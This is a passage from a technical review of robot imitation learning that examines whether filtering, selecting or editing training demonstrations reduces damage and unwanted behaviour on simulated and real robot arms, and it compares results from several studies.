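A direct test would be to run the same motions in a simulator and on a real robot, and compare the errors in peak force with the errors in distance from fragile objects. Neither Balaji and colleagues nor Ahmed and Begum report paired force measurements, so for now the hypothesis is plausible mainly because of the physics.

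### Leaving room for people

It is harder for a robot to avoid something that moves. In *MobileH2R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used only simulated people and demonstrations to train a mobile robot to take objects from a person's hand. A motion planner produced the demonstrations, so they contained no human operator mistakes. The planner used the simulated person's future positions over the next 1.5 seconds to keep the robot clear of the body throughout. It also had the robot face the person when it stopped, about 0.5 to 0.8 metres away, so that it did not reach around from behind.

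The policy trained on these demonstrations touched the person in 10.9% of simulated trials, averaged over three test sets. The rate rose to 16.1% when the planner did not look ahead, and to 19.8% when it looked ahead but did not have to stop in front of the person. Rates differed widely between test sets. In scenes where people did things like run, dance or walk downstairs, the policy touched the person in 20.5% of trials even with both precautions.

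Wang and colleagues replaced the riskier demonstrations with safer ones instead of deleting them, so they did not have to give up any data. Their results still suggest a limit to filtering. They trained mostly on successful planner runs, and in their tests a handover succeeded only if the robot touched nobody. If the same definition applied to the planner, all three policies learned mostly from demonstrations without human contact. The policies still differed in how often they touched people, and a filter that deleted only episodes with contact would have treated all three datasets as equally clean.

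On a real Galbot G1 robot, the policy completed 24 of 30 simple handovers and 19 of 30 difficult ones, in which people might sit, walk downstairs or deliberately make the task harder. An earlier method, retrained on the new simulated scenes, completed 12 and 9. Wang and colleagues report only success counts for the real-robot trials, not how often the robot made contact with people. They also compared only these two policies in these trials, so the increase in contact from 10.9% to 16.1% was measured only in simulation.

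### Choosing simulated demonstrations with real trials

Another way to deal with the gap is to keep only the simulated demonstrations that help on the real robot. In the real-robot part of *TUCO*, Zhu and colleagues started with 1,200 simulated demonstrations and 10 successful real runs for each of three tasks. They selected 600 of the simulated demonstrations and trained a new policy on those and the 10 real runs.

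The method estimates how giving simulated demonstration $i$ more weight in training would change the probability of real run $r$. If $X_{ri}$ is that estimate and $y_r$ is the value of the run, the demonstration's usefulness is

$$q_i = \sum_r y_r X_{ri}$$

A second term favours demonstrations that support different real runs from the demonstrations already selected, which avoids keeping many near-duplicates. The table shows how often each policy succeeded in 40 real trials per task.

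| Training data | Peg | Stack cube | Cupcake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 real runs only | 15% | 35% | 0% |
| Real runs and all 1,200 simulated demonstrations | 17.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Real runs and 600 random simulated demonstrations | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Real runs and 600 demonstrations selected by TUCO | 82.5% | 75% | 100% |

The random selections show that using fewer demonstrations does not explain the improvement. The choice of which demonstrations to keep can make a large difference, even when all of them come from the same simulator.

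Zhu and colleagues measured success rather than damage. They gave every successful real run a value of 1, so a run that reached the goal after knocking over a glass would have counted as much as a careful one. The formula could also account for damage if damaging runs had a value of −1, as failed runs do in the simulated version of the method. Demonstrations that made damaging runs more likely would then be rated less useful. The labels would come from real objects, which would avoid the errors in simulated contact forces, but someone would have to record real runs in which objects broke or at least fell over.

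### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Two of these studies report success rates for similar tests in simulation and on a real robot.

| Method and task | Simulated success | Real success | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileH2R, simple handover | 63.8% | 80.0% | 30 |
| MobileH2R, difficult handover | 53.4% | 63.3% | 30 |
| Earlier handover method, simple | 46.8% | 40.0% | 30 |
| Earlier handover method, difficult | 32.9% | 30.0% | 30 |
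| Picking a sweet, no monitor | 20.0% | 25.0% | 50 |
| Picking a sweet, TAIL-Safe | 100% | 100% | 50 |
| Moving an object to a bowl, no monitor | 23.3% | 20.0% | 50 |
| Moving an object to a bowl, TAIL-Safe | 100% | 100% | 50 |

The simulated and real results agree well. In both studies, the method that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. Each handover result comes from only 30 real trials, so even the 16-point gap in the first row could be due to chance. However, the real handovers only loosely imitated the simulated ones, and researchers are more likely to publish results that transferred well.

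Neither study reports damage scores for the same policies in both simulation and reality. Balaji and colleagues assessed damage in both settings, but the policies in their main simulated experiment used images, while those on the real arm used object positions. They do not report how the position-based policies scored in simulation.

A simulator can match the real damage rate and still label the wrong episodes. Suppose that out of 100 recorded episodes, 30 cause damage in the simulator and 30 cause damage on a real robot. If the two sets are unrelated, they overlap in about 9 episodes. Deleting the 30 that the simulator marked as damaging leaves 70, of which about 21 would cause real damage. That is still 30%, so the filter hasn't reduced the share of damaging episodes.

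To check the labels, researchers would have to replay some episodes that the filter kept and some that it deleted on a real robot. They could use cheap glasses and a dummy laptop, and a few dozen replays per task would be enough to reveal a filter as poor as the one in this example.

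## Does filtering work on demonstrations recorded on a real robot?

The OopsieVerse hardware test combined filtering with a move from simulation to a real arm, and probably with better data collection too. In a simpler test, a team records demonstrations on a real arm, trains one policy on all of them and another on the same set minus the unwanted ones, and runs both policies on that arm. This test doesn't use simulated contact forces, and the two policies differ only in whether their training data included the unwanted demonstrations.

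### The cup-transport study

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, ran this test on an AgileX PiPER arm with two cameras. The robot had to carry a cup to a target and set it down. In 100 of the 130 demonstrations, the operator released the cup in the right place. In the other 30, the operator carried the cup to a displaced release point, where it toppled the target.

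They were mainly interested in privacy and wanted to know what it takes to remove someone's demonstrations from a trained policy after that person withdraws consent. They set up the case themselves and recorded all the demonstrations, so they knew exactly which 30 to delete.

They tested two kinds of policy on the robot. ACT, a compact policy they trained from scratch, plans 50 actions at a time and executes the first 25. π0.5 is a VLA with 3 billion parameters. They left its pretrained network unchanged and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, on the cup demonstrations, so filtered retraining meant training a new adapter on the 100 good demonstrations. They also trained a third kind, Diffusion Policy, but compared its outputs only on stored observations.

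The table shows the results of 20 trials per policy. "Knocked" counts the failures in which the arm swayed and knocked the target.

| Training data | ACT: succeeded | ACT: knocked | π0.5: succeeded | π0.5: knocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 130 demonstrations | 5 | 14 | 2 | 17 |
| The 100 good demonstrations | 20 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

The only failure after retraining on the filtered data was a cup dropped short of the target. The 95% intervals for success before and after filtering are far apart for both models. They rose from 11–47% to 84–100% for ACT and from 3–30% to 76–99% for π0.5. The study has no random-deletion control, but one is hardly necessary, because deleting 30 demonstrations at random would leave about 23 bad ones among the remaining 100, the same share as before.

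This is the strongest evidence so far that deleting harmful demonstrations can stop a real robot from copying them. But it is a favourable case, because knocking over the target made the robot fail the task. A curator who kept only successful episodes would probably have removed the same 30 demonstrations. The study doesn't test demonstrations that complete the task but cause damage, and nobody measured force or breakage.

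#### How a minority of bad episodes took over

Only 23% of the 130 demonstrations showed the wrong release point, but the policies trained on all of them knocked the target in 70% and 85% of trials. As with the glass of water near the laptop, harm was much more common in the policy's behavior than in its training data.

The arm's recorded movements suggest that the π0.5 policy trained on all the data did not switch at random between the two release points. It released the cup at an average base angle of 11.3 degrees, with a standard deviation of only 1.5. The retrained policy averaged 15.1 degrees with a similar spread. Random switching would have produced two clusters of release angles, but the first policy consistently released the cup near one displaced point.

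Whether the harm appeared depended on where the cup started. The π0.5 policy trained on all the data succeeded from two of the 20 starting positions, so an evaluator who tested only those two would have seen no harm.

Filtering also made the grasp more consistent. The arm's angle at the moment of grasping varied by 5.9 degrees with the policy trained on all the data and by 0.8 degrees with the policy retrained on the filtered data. The bad episodes had therefore affected the grasp as well as the release.

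#### How the trials were run

Li and colleagues used several of the safeguards that the OopsieVerse test lacked. They tested every policy from the same 20 cup positions in the same order, so the results can be compared position by position. They set each position with a template, which they removed before the trial so that the robot's cameras never saw it. For ACT, only the retrained policy succeeded from 15 of the positions, and the other policy never succeeded where the retrained one failed.

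After the robot sessions, they also judged 200 shuffled, anonymised video clips of these policies and several edited ones, and only then opened the file that matched clips to policies. The blind verdicts agreed with those recorded during the trials in 199 cases. The judge's expectations evidently made little difference when the outcome was as visible as a toppled target.

The main weakness is that the team ran all the trials of one policy before starting the next, partly because switching π0.5 policies meant restarting a server. Drift between sessions could therefore have affected the comparison. The session for the ACT policy trained on all the data also had an equipment fault and a 29-minute gap partway through. For that policy, the team scored only the 20 trials in the four complete blocks of five after the gap, a rule it set before scoring.

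Drift of this kind could change a result by a few trials, but it would have to be very large to turn 2 successes into 19, and to favour filtering on both kinds of policy. Li and colleagues have published a plan for a stricter test, which runs the policies in random order within each session and uses two blind judges, but they have not yet carried it out.

The trials also don't show how much results vary from one training run to another. In a simulated test from the same study, policies learned to push a T-shaped block to a goal from 206 good episodes, with or without 80 mirrored episodes that pushed it to the wrong place. Five policies trained without the mirrored episodes succeeded in 64% to 77% of attempts, and three trained with them succeeded in 52% to 63%. The ranges don't overlap, but the average gap of about 15 percentage points is much smaller than the gap on the real arm.

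### Editing a policy instead of retraining it

Filtered retraining requires the original demonstrations, which a company that bought a trained policy may not have. The computing power needed to retrain a large policy every time someone finds a new hazard is also expensive. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper substitute that adjusts the existing policy for fewer than 500 training steps.

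MoRE (Mode Redirection) first trains a small classifier, on episodes labelled by behaviour mode, to recognise which mode the policy is heading for, such as handing over a knife handle-first or blade-first. The classifier uses the robot's current observation and the actions the policy is about to take when the policy is Diffusion Policy, and the network's internal representation of the camera images and the instruction when it is π0.5.

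Wang and colleagues then freeze the classifier and adjust the policy to reduce a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{redirect}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{redirect}} = -\log \sum_{m \in S} p_m$$

Here $S$ is the set of wanted modes and $p_m$ is the probability that the classifier gives to mode $m$. The redirect loss is 1.61 if the classifier gives handle-first a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. Because the classifier can't change, training can reduce this loss only by changing the policy. The retain loss penalises changes that make the policy worse at the wanted mode. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.002 or 0.005 in the main experiments.

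The method needs both the retain loss and the redirect loss. In a simulated task, a four-legged robot had to walk past an obstacle on a chosen side. With the full method, it reached the goal on the correct side in 84% of runs. With the retain loss alone, it always reached the goal but took the correct side in only 49% of runs. With the redirect loss alone, it reached the goal in only 53% of runs, and on the correct side in 27% of all runs.

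A gate applies the redirect loss only before the robot has clearly committed to an unwanted mode, because steering it towards a handle-first handover makes little sense once the blade is in front of the person. On a simulated pushing task, removing the gate lowered success from about 81% to 73%. The developers discard the classifier after the edit, so the policy runs as fast as before.

#### Editing compared with filtered retraining

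In simulation, Wang and colleagues compared the edited policies with policies retrained from scratch on demonstrations of only the wanted modes. The table shows the share of runs that completed the task in a wanted mode, averaged over the different choices of wanted mode.

| Simulated task | Trained on all modes | Filtered retraining | Edited with MoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block (2 modes) | 50.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
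| Push past a wall (2 modes) | 37.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Push between pillars (4 modes, 1 wanted) | 21.5% | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| Four-legged robot (2 modes) | 50.0% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Push past a wall, π0.5 (2 modes) | 41.0% | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Push between pillars, π0.5 (4 modes, 2 wanted) | 41.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |

Retraining on the filtered demonstrations removed the unwanted modes almost completely. In every two-mode task, the retrained policies used the wanted mode in every run they completed, so the only remaining failures were unfinished runs. On the pillar task, Diffusion Policy's completion rate fell from 86% to 75%, possibly because keeping one route out of four leaves much less data.

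Editing came close to filtered retraining on most tasks, and it can work without the original data. On the T-shaped block task, Wang and colleagues also edited the policy using labelled recordings of its own runs. The edited policy used the wanted mode in 88% of runs.

#### Editing on a real arm

The hardware experiments used a Franka Research 3 arm on four tasks, with 40 demonstrations of each behaviour mode per task. These are the results after editing.

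| Task | Wanted mode | Completed in the wanted mode | Completed in any mode | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a knife (π0.5) | Handle-first | 60% | 75% | 20 |
| Hand over a knife (π0.5) | Blade-first | 80% | 95% | 20 |
| Place a knife | Left (hand) | 85% | 85% | 20 |
| Place a knife | Right (box) | 75% | 75% | 20 |
| Move a block around an obstacle | Left | 85% | 85% | 20 |
| Move a block around an obstacle | Right | 100% | 100% | 20 |
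| Place a bottle | Left | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| Place a bottle | Middle | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| Place a bottle | Right | 100% | 100% | 10 |

On the bottle task, they also counted two of the three positions as acceptable. The unedited policy put the bottle in an acceptable position in 50% of trials on average, and the edited policies did so every time. The unedited policy already completed the task in 95% of trials, so almost all of this improvement came from choosing a different position.

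The knife handover is the most relevant task for safety and had the weakest result. The policy edited to prefer handle-first completed 15 of 20 handovers but still presented the blade in 3 of those 15, so a developer couldn't put that robot in a home. Wang and colleagues describe the method as a way to control modes, not as a certified safety layer. The edit towards blade-first worked at least as well, because the loss contains no information about which end of a knife is dangerous except what the labels supply.

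Wang and colleagues report no real-robot results for retraining on filtered demonstrations. Their robot trials tested editing, and their evidence on deletion comes from simulation.

*Foundation + Edited Checkpoints*, an informal model card for knife-passing policies edited with the project's code, reports a success rate of about 40% for an unedited policy on the real robot, but does not give the number of trials or link the policy to the published results. In one series of failed edits, the classifier's average probability for the wanted mode rose to 0.998, while the policy's predicted actions moved by at most 7% of the difference between going left and going right. The developers had used the same classifier to make the edit and to judge it, so the policy had learned to score well on the classifier without changing what the arm would do. They concluded that only trials on the robot could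 show whether these edits had worked.

### What an edit leaves behind

Li and colleagues also tested edits on the cup task, including one that works like MoRE. At the moments when the policy starts to head for the wrong release point, their redirect edit trains it to take actions copied from good demonstrations in similar situations. They compared this with two simpler edits. One kept training the policy on the 100 good demonstrations for the same number of steps. The other, gradient ascent, trained the policy to predict the 30 bad demonstrations less accurately.

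They then tested whether each policy still contained traces of the 30 bad episodes. A policy usually predicts the actions in its training episodes more accurately than those in similar episodes it wasn't trained on, so the test ranks the 30 bad episodes and 10 similar unused ones by prediction error. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen bad episode has a lower prediction error than a randomly chosen unused one. A score of 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly, and random guessing would score 0.5.

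| Policy | ACT: succeeded, of 20 | ACT: trace score | π0.5: succeeded, of 20 | π0.5: trace score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered retraining | 20 | 0.639 | 19 | 0.558 |
| Redirect edit | 18 | 1.000 | 17 | 1.000 |
| More training on good episodes | 9 | 1.000 | 18 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 0.533 to 0.997 | 8 | 1.000 |
| No edit | 5 | 1.000 | 2 | 1.000 |

The retrained policies never saw any of these 40 episodes, so their scores show what to expect when there are no traces. The scores exceed 0.5 because the groups are small. Li and colleagues got similar scores when they shuffled the episodes' labels.

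The redirect edit restored ACT to 18 successes out of 20, and none of the failures involved swaying into the target. But the test still identified the 30 episodes perfectly, because the edit had changed what the robot did at the critical moment and left most of the policy's memory of those episodes in place. The moments it targeted made up only 8.6% of the bad episodes, and in those moments the edited policy's prediction error rose to about the retrained policy's level. Over the last 37% of each episode, after the cup had left the correct route, the edited policy's error was still only a fifth of the retrained policy's, barely higher than before the edit.

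For someone who has withdrawn consent, this means the data is still in the policy. A developer who only wants the robot to stop knocking things over may not care about the remaining traces, but they could still be dangerous. Li and colleagues note that the repair holds only in situations like those in the training data. If something pushes the arm far along the old route, the edited policy may continue to the wrong release point. Retraining on filtered data removes the examples of that route, but the retrained policy would then have to extrapolate.

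After 200 steps of gradient ascent, the ACT policy's trace score was 0.650, almost the same as after filtered retraining. But its actions had moved further from those of the retrained policy, so a low trace score is not evidence that a policy behaves safely.

Continuing to train on good episodes worked well for π0.5 and much less well for ACT. This method needs no classifier and no analysis of when the policy goes wrong, so it is worth trying first on a large pretrained policy, as long as the developers then test the result on the robot.

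Unlike filtered retraining, redirection also requires episodes that begin normally and go wrong at an identifiable point. In the simulated task with mirrored episodes, the robot was heading for the wrong goal throughout, and only 3.65% of moments were suitable for intervening. That was below the 5% minimum that Li and colleagues had set in advance, so they did not attempt the edit.

### Known labels and clear-cut modes

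In both studies, the researchers knew which episodes were unwanted. Li and colleagues had a list of 30 episode numbers, and Wang and colleagues labelled the modes of their real-robot demonstrations as they recorded them. Someone filtering old recordings has to find the damaging episodes first, and the detectors described earlier make mistakes.

Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in a separate simulated task, using prediction error to pick the 60 most suspicious demonstrations. All 60 were bad when the researchers had constructed the bad demonstrations themselves, but only 43% were when the bad demonstrations were real recordings by less skilled operators. In the second case, deleting all 60 would remove about 34 acceptable demonstrations along with 26 poor ones.

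The unwanted behaviour was also consistent. All 30 bad cup demonstrations went to the same kind of wrong place, and a knife handover is either handle-first or blade-first. Accidents in a household dataset are more varied. One operator might grip an egg too hard, another might clip a bottle with the arm's elbow, and a third might spill water. Each accident might appear only once or twice, so its effect on the policy is probably weaker and harder to measure. Li and colleagues deliberately left out random errors that average to zero. In their simulated tests on such errors, ordinary further training on good data worked better than redirection.

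Deletion also does little harm when the modes are clear-cut. The 100 good cup demonstrations covered the whole task, so deleting the other 30 did not leave the kind of gap in coverage described earlier.

A blade-first handover also doesn't count as a damaging demonstration in the sense used so far unless somebody gets cut. It is still a hazardous way to complete a task, but a damage score based only on injuries would leave it in the training data. Filtering by mode can remove such hazards, but only after a person has decided which modes are dangerous.

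### When several people correct a robot in turn

The cup and knife datasets were fixed before training, but some robots keep learning from people's corrections after they go into use. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated this to test whether deleting one person's corrections removes that person's influence.

In the main task, a robot carries an object through one of two gaps in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. A second task uses a simulated three-joint arm. Three scripted users take turns, each with a preferred gap, drop position and speed. After each session of ten attempts, the policy trains for 200 steps. Half of every batch comes from the latest corrections, a quarter from corrections stored from earlier sessions and a quarter from the original demonstrations.

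Removal aims to produce the robot that would exist if the person had never taken part. In a simulation, Pathak and Krishna can create that robot by rerunning everything without the person. They then measure how differently it acts from the robot left after removal, and compare that difference with the ordinary variation between training runs.

When users took over control completely, the usual remedy of deleting one person's corrections and retraining on the rest in one pass ended 1.3 times as far from the goal as training variation would explain. This was mostly because the order of training was lost. In normal use, the latest sessions influence the policy most, and mixing all the corrections together removes that effect. Repeating the remaining sessions in their original order came as close to the goal as training variation allowed. Developers who want to be able to remove a person's corrections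 later should therefore store the order of the updates as well as who gave each correction.

Deletion failed more seriously when users only nudged the robot. The system then stored a blend of the robot's own action and the one the user wanted:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{user}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that user A has taught the robot to head for the lower gap (−1) and user B wants the upper gap (+1). If B's nudge has a strength $\alpha$ of 0.3, the stored action is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. B's correction still trains the policy to head for the lower gap, only less strongly. Deleting all of A's corrections leaves B's correction in the data, even though it still reflects what A taught the robot.

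At nudge strengths between 0.2 and 0.6, no removal method that Pathak and Krishna tested reached the goal. Even when they replaced each stored action using the user's true preference, which a real operator wouldn't know, the robot's actions stayed about as far from the goal. A had also changed which situations B saw and corrected, and no log contains the corrections B would have made otherwise.

The researchers also added a harmful user, H, who put objects down just outside the goal area. With H among the three users, the simulated arm completed its task in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% for an arm H had never used. After H was excluded, as an operator might do, the remaining users all corrected the bad drop position, so it faded quickly.

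The robot kept using H's choice of gap for longer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often it used H's gap than a robot that had never interacted with H. The remaining users all preferred the other gap. A round is one session with each of them.

| Rounds without H | H's stored corrections kept | H's stored corrections deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 66 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
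| 8 | 10 | 1 |

The habit persisted because training kept using H's old corrections. Deleting those corrections from storage removed almost all of the habit within two rounds, with no other change and no retraining from scratch. Excluding a careless operator from future sessions is therefore not enough if the robot keeps learning from that operator's old recordings.

These results come from small networks and perfectly consistent scripted users. H's habits made the robot fail or take a different route, but they didn't break anything. Real people change their minds and mix takeovers with nudges, which would make their influence harder to separate. It can also be difficult to find the person responsible. Pathak and Krishna replayed the log without each user in turn and identified H as the most influential of three users in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were random, the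 same method found the most influential one only about half the time.

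## Does selecting demonstrations for task success also remove damage?

Most research on choosing robot demonstrations aims to make policies complete more tasks. If the same methods also removed damaging demonstrations, curators would not need damage labels, which episode filtering requires and few datasets have.

The simplest method keeps the successful episodes and deletes the rest. Whether that helps depends on which episodes did the damage. Suppose 100 episodes divide up like this (the numbers are invented):

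| | Damage | No damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Failure | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| All episodes | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Deleting the failures removes 10 damaging episodes but also 20 harmless ones, so the damaging share rises from 40% to 43%. The share rises whenever successes are damaging more often than failures. If 20 of the 30 failures were damaging, it would fall from 50% to 43%. In both cases, 30 damaging successes stay in the data for the policy to copy.

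More elaborate methods also choose between successful demonstrations, so they could in principle remove some of those 30.

### Selecting by how the policy performs

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) observe in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* that some strategies work for a person but not for a robot. For example, an operator might pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but the spoon may slip when a robot tries the same grip. Their method, Demo-SCORE, uses the robot's failures to find demonstrations of such strategies.

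They first train a policy on all the data and run versions of it saved at several stages of training, noting whether each run succeeds. A small classifier then learns to estimate the probability $q(s_t)$ that a run will succeed from the robot's own position readings $s_t$ at one moment. They train one classifier on the runs of each version except the last, and choose the one that best predicts the last version's results. Demo-SCORE keeps a demonstration of $T$ steps if

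$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(s_t) > \gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is the classifier's average estimate over the runs it learned from.

On a real two-armed ALOHA robot, with 30 trials per policy, Demo-SCORE raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points on four tasks, such as putting a spoon in a holder and picking a strawberry from a crowded platter. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, the success rate rose from 0% to 20%. Chen and colleagues did not measure damage, force or unsafe contact.

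Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, so it needs examples of both. The countertop-wiping policy in OopsieVerse completed the task in every run, even though most of the runs were unsafe. Demo-SCORE would label them all as successes, and the classifier would have no failures to learn from.

Collecting the runs can itself be dangerous. Chen and colleagues used 100 to 125 real runs per task to train and check the classifiers. If the uncurated policy were as unsafe as the baseline in the OopsieVerse hardware test, at least 75 of those runs would involve visible harm.

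Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, need fewer runs and estimate the effect of each demonstration separately. As in TUCO, the idea is to estimate what would change if a demonstration counted slightly more in training. Influence functions, the technique they use, do this without retraining the policy. Here the quantity of interest is the expected return $J$, the policy's average result when a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1. If $\epsilon$ is a small extra weight on demonstration $\xi$, its influence is

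$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{dJ}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a run of the policy, $R(\tau)$ its return and $T$ its length. The inner term estimates how extra training on the demonstrated action $a$ would change the log-probability of the action $a'$ that the robot took:

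$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a)$$

The two gradients measure how the robot's action and the training loss $\ell$ on the demonstrated action change with the policy's parameters $\theta$. The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the whole training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move. A demonstration therefore scores well if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely.

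Suppose a policy shelves the cereal box in all four of its test runs but breaks the wineglass in two of them. One demonstration, in which the operator shoved the glass aside, contributes 0.3 to the inner sum (after division by $T$) in each damaging run and nothing in the others. Its score is (0.3 + 0.3)/4 = 0.15, so CUPID counts it as helpful. If the two damaging runs had a return of −1, the score would be −0.15 and the demonstration would be a candidate for deletion. (These numbers are invented.)

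This is the same adaptation suggested for TUCO, and it would take little work because someone would have to judge only the policy's own runs (25 per task in the real-robot experiments) rather than all 120 to 160 demonstrations. Agia and colleagues used only success and failure, so it is unknown how well this would work.

CUPID was tested on a real Franka arm with 25 trials per policy. In one task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle after the weight inside the bin had been redistributed. The original policy slid the bin and failed in every trial. Policies trained on CUPID's selections lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

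Another task was to pull a book from a shelf. When a second book lay on top, the robot had to pull vertically, but the original policy often pulled horizontally and made the top book fall. It had learned to associate a white background with the horizontal pull. Selection with CUPID raised success from 44% (95% interval 27–63%) to 84% (65–94%), with 25 trials each.

Of these selection experiments, this one comes closest to reducing harm on a real robot. It worked because dropping the second book counted as failing the task, as toppling the target did in the cup-transport study. If the success test had checked only whether the target book came out, CUPID would have had no basis for selecting against the horizontal pull.

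Selecting demonstrations for task success can also favour damaging ones. If shoving a glass aside gets the box onto the shelf in 95% of attempts and steering around the glass works in 80%, Demo-SCORE and CUPID should both tend to select the shoving demonstrations over the steering ones.

### Selecting by resemblance to good examples

*Quality over Quantity* avoids test runs by comparing the training data with a small set of good demonstrations. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, compute a gradient $g(s,a)$ for each recorded action, which describes how the policy's parameters would have to change to make that action more likely, and scale it to length 1. The score of a training example is its best match in the set of good demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$:

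$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}} g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

A score near 1 means training on the example would also teach the policy the matching good action. The method averages the scores over each episode and keeps the episodes with the highest averages.

In Lee and colleagues' main real-robot test, a Franka arm had to grasp a banana. The dataset contained 60 successful and 40 failed demonstrations, and 10 more successful ones served as good examples. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 86.7% of attempts when fine-tuned on the demonstrations their method selected, compared with 56.7% for the best competing selection method. Both figures are averages over three runs, and they do not state how many trials each run included. They measured only success, and the failures their method removed were missed grasps rather than breakages.

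The method might be easier to redirect towards safety than Demo-SCORE, because the curator chooses the good examples. The curator could use ten demonstrations known to be gentle instead of ten known only to have succeeded. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that subtracts an episode's resemblance to failed runs, and a curator could replace those failed runs with damaging ones.

Averaging over the episode would make brief accidents hard to detect, though. Suppose a 200-step demonstration scores 0.8 at every step except four, when the arm knocks a bottle and the score drops to −0.2. The average falls only to 0.78. Demo-SCORE has the same weakness because it also averages over the episode. A damaging route that differs from the safe one for several seconds would be easier to detect.

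### Selecting smoother movements

In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) rank lay users' demonstrations by how the robot's hand moves, without needing test runs or good examples. They use a Fourier transform to split the hand's recorded position into slow and fast oscillations, then add up the power at all frequencies. They expect inexperienced users' jitters and corrections to add power, so they delete the demonstrations with the highest totals.

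Sojib and colleagues tested this with five older adults at a retirement facility, who recorded 92 demonstrations of opening a microwave with a Franka arm. For each participant, they fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0.5 once on all of that person's demonstrations and once on the 60% with the lowest scores. Over 20 trials per policy, mean success was 15% with all the demonstrations and 38% with the selected ones. Every participant's policy improved, though two of them gained only one success in 20 trials. The researchers did not test deleting demonstrations at random or measure how hard the robot pulled on the door.

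The formula they give probably doesn't measure smoothness. If $x_d(t)$ is the hand's position along axis $d$ at step $t$, and $X_d(k)$ its Fourier transform at frequency $k$, the score is

$$W = \sum_{d}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} |X_d(k)|^2 = T\sum_{d}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_d(t)^2$$

The second equality is Parseval's theorem, a standard result that the paper does not discuss. It means that $W$ depends on the length of the recording and the hand's distance from the coordinate origin, but not on the order of the positions. Shuffling the positions at random would produce a very jerky movement with the same score.

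If an operator makes the same movement at half the speed, both $T$ and the sum double, so $W$ becomes about four times as large. Unless the code normalises or weights the frequencies in a way the formula doesn't show, the method mostly removes long demonstrations. Removing them could still improve task success, because long recordings by non-experts often contain trial and error. But it would also remove demonstrations in which someone opened the door slowly to avoid slamming it.

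The following table summarises the real-robot results.

| Method | Task | Trials per policy | Success before selection | Success after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo-SCORE | Fill and deliver a cup of jellybeans | 30 | 0% | 20% |
| CUPID | Tuck a bin under a receptacle | 25 | 0% | 84–88% |
| CUPID | Pull out a book | 25 | 44% | 84% |
| Quality over Quantity | Grasp a banana | Not stated | 56.7% (best competing method) | 86.7% |
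| Frequency score | Open a microwave | 20, for each of five users | 15% | 38% |

Selecting demonstrations doesn't reliably improve even task success. In simulated tests by Sojib and colleagues, deleting half the data with CUPID lowered average success from 58% to 53%. Agia and colleagues, who developed CUPID, found one simulated task, fitting a square nut over a peg, where removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

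### Successful robots that behave unsafely

None of these studies counted damage before and after selection. There is more evidence on whether policies that are better at completing tasks are also safer.

Fan and colleagues tested nine policies in RoboCasa-365, a simulated kitchen, with 900 runs per policy. For each policy, between 38% and 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. On a simpler set of simulated tabletop tasks, the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% broke a rule in 18% to 28% of all runs.

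In the kitchen, policies that succeeded more often were not safer. Among five policies tested from the same starting conditions, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of runs without a violation stayed between 49% and 52%. Of all nine policies, the one with the highest success rate ranked sixth for safety.

The percentages depend heavily on the force limit. On average, 46% of successful kitchen runs were unsafe with the standard limit of 200 newtons, compared with 71% at 100 newtons and 26% at 500. Brief spikes in the simulated forces explain some of the violations, but not most. When Fan and colleagues ignored excessive forces that lasted only one control step, 26% to 46% of successful runs were still unsafe. A violation also doesn't always mean that something would have broken.

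Balaji and colleagues measured damage more directly when they ran NVIDIA's GR00T in OopsieVerse without training it further on their tasks. They counted a completion as safe if GR00T reached the goal without any damage event.

| Simulated task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
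| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |

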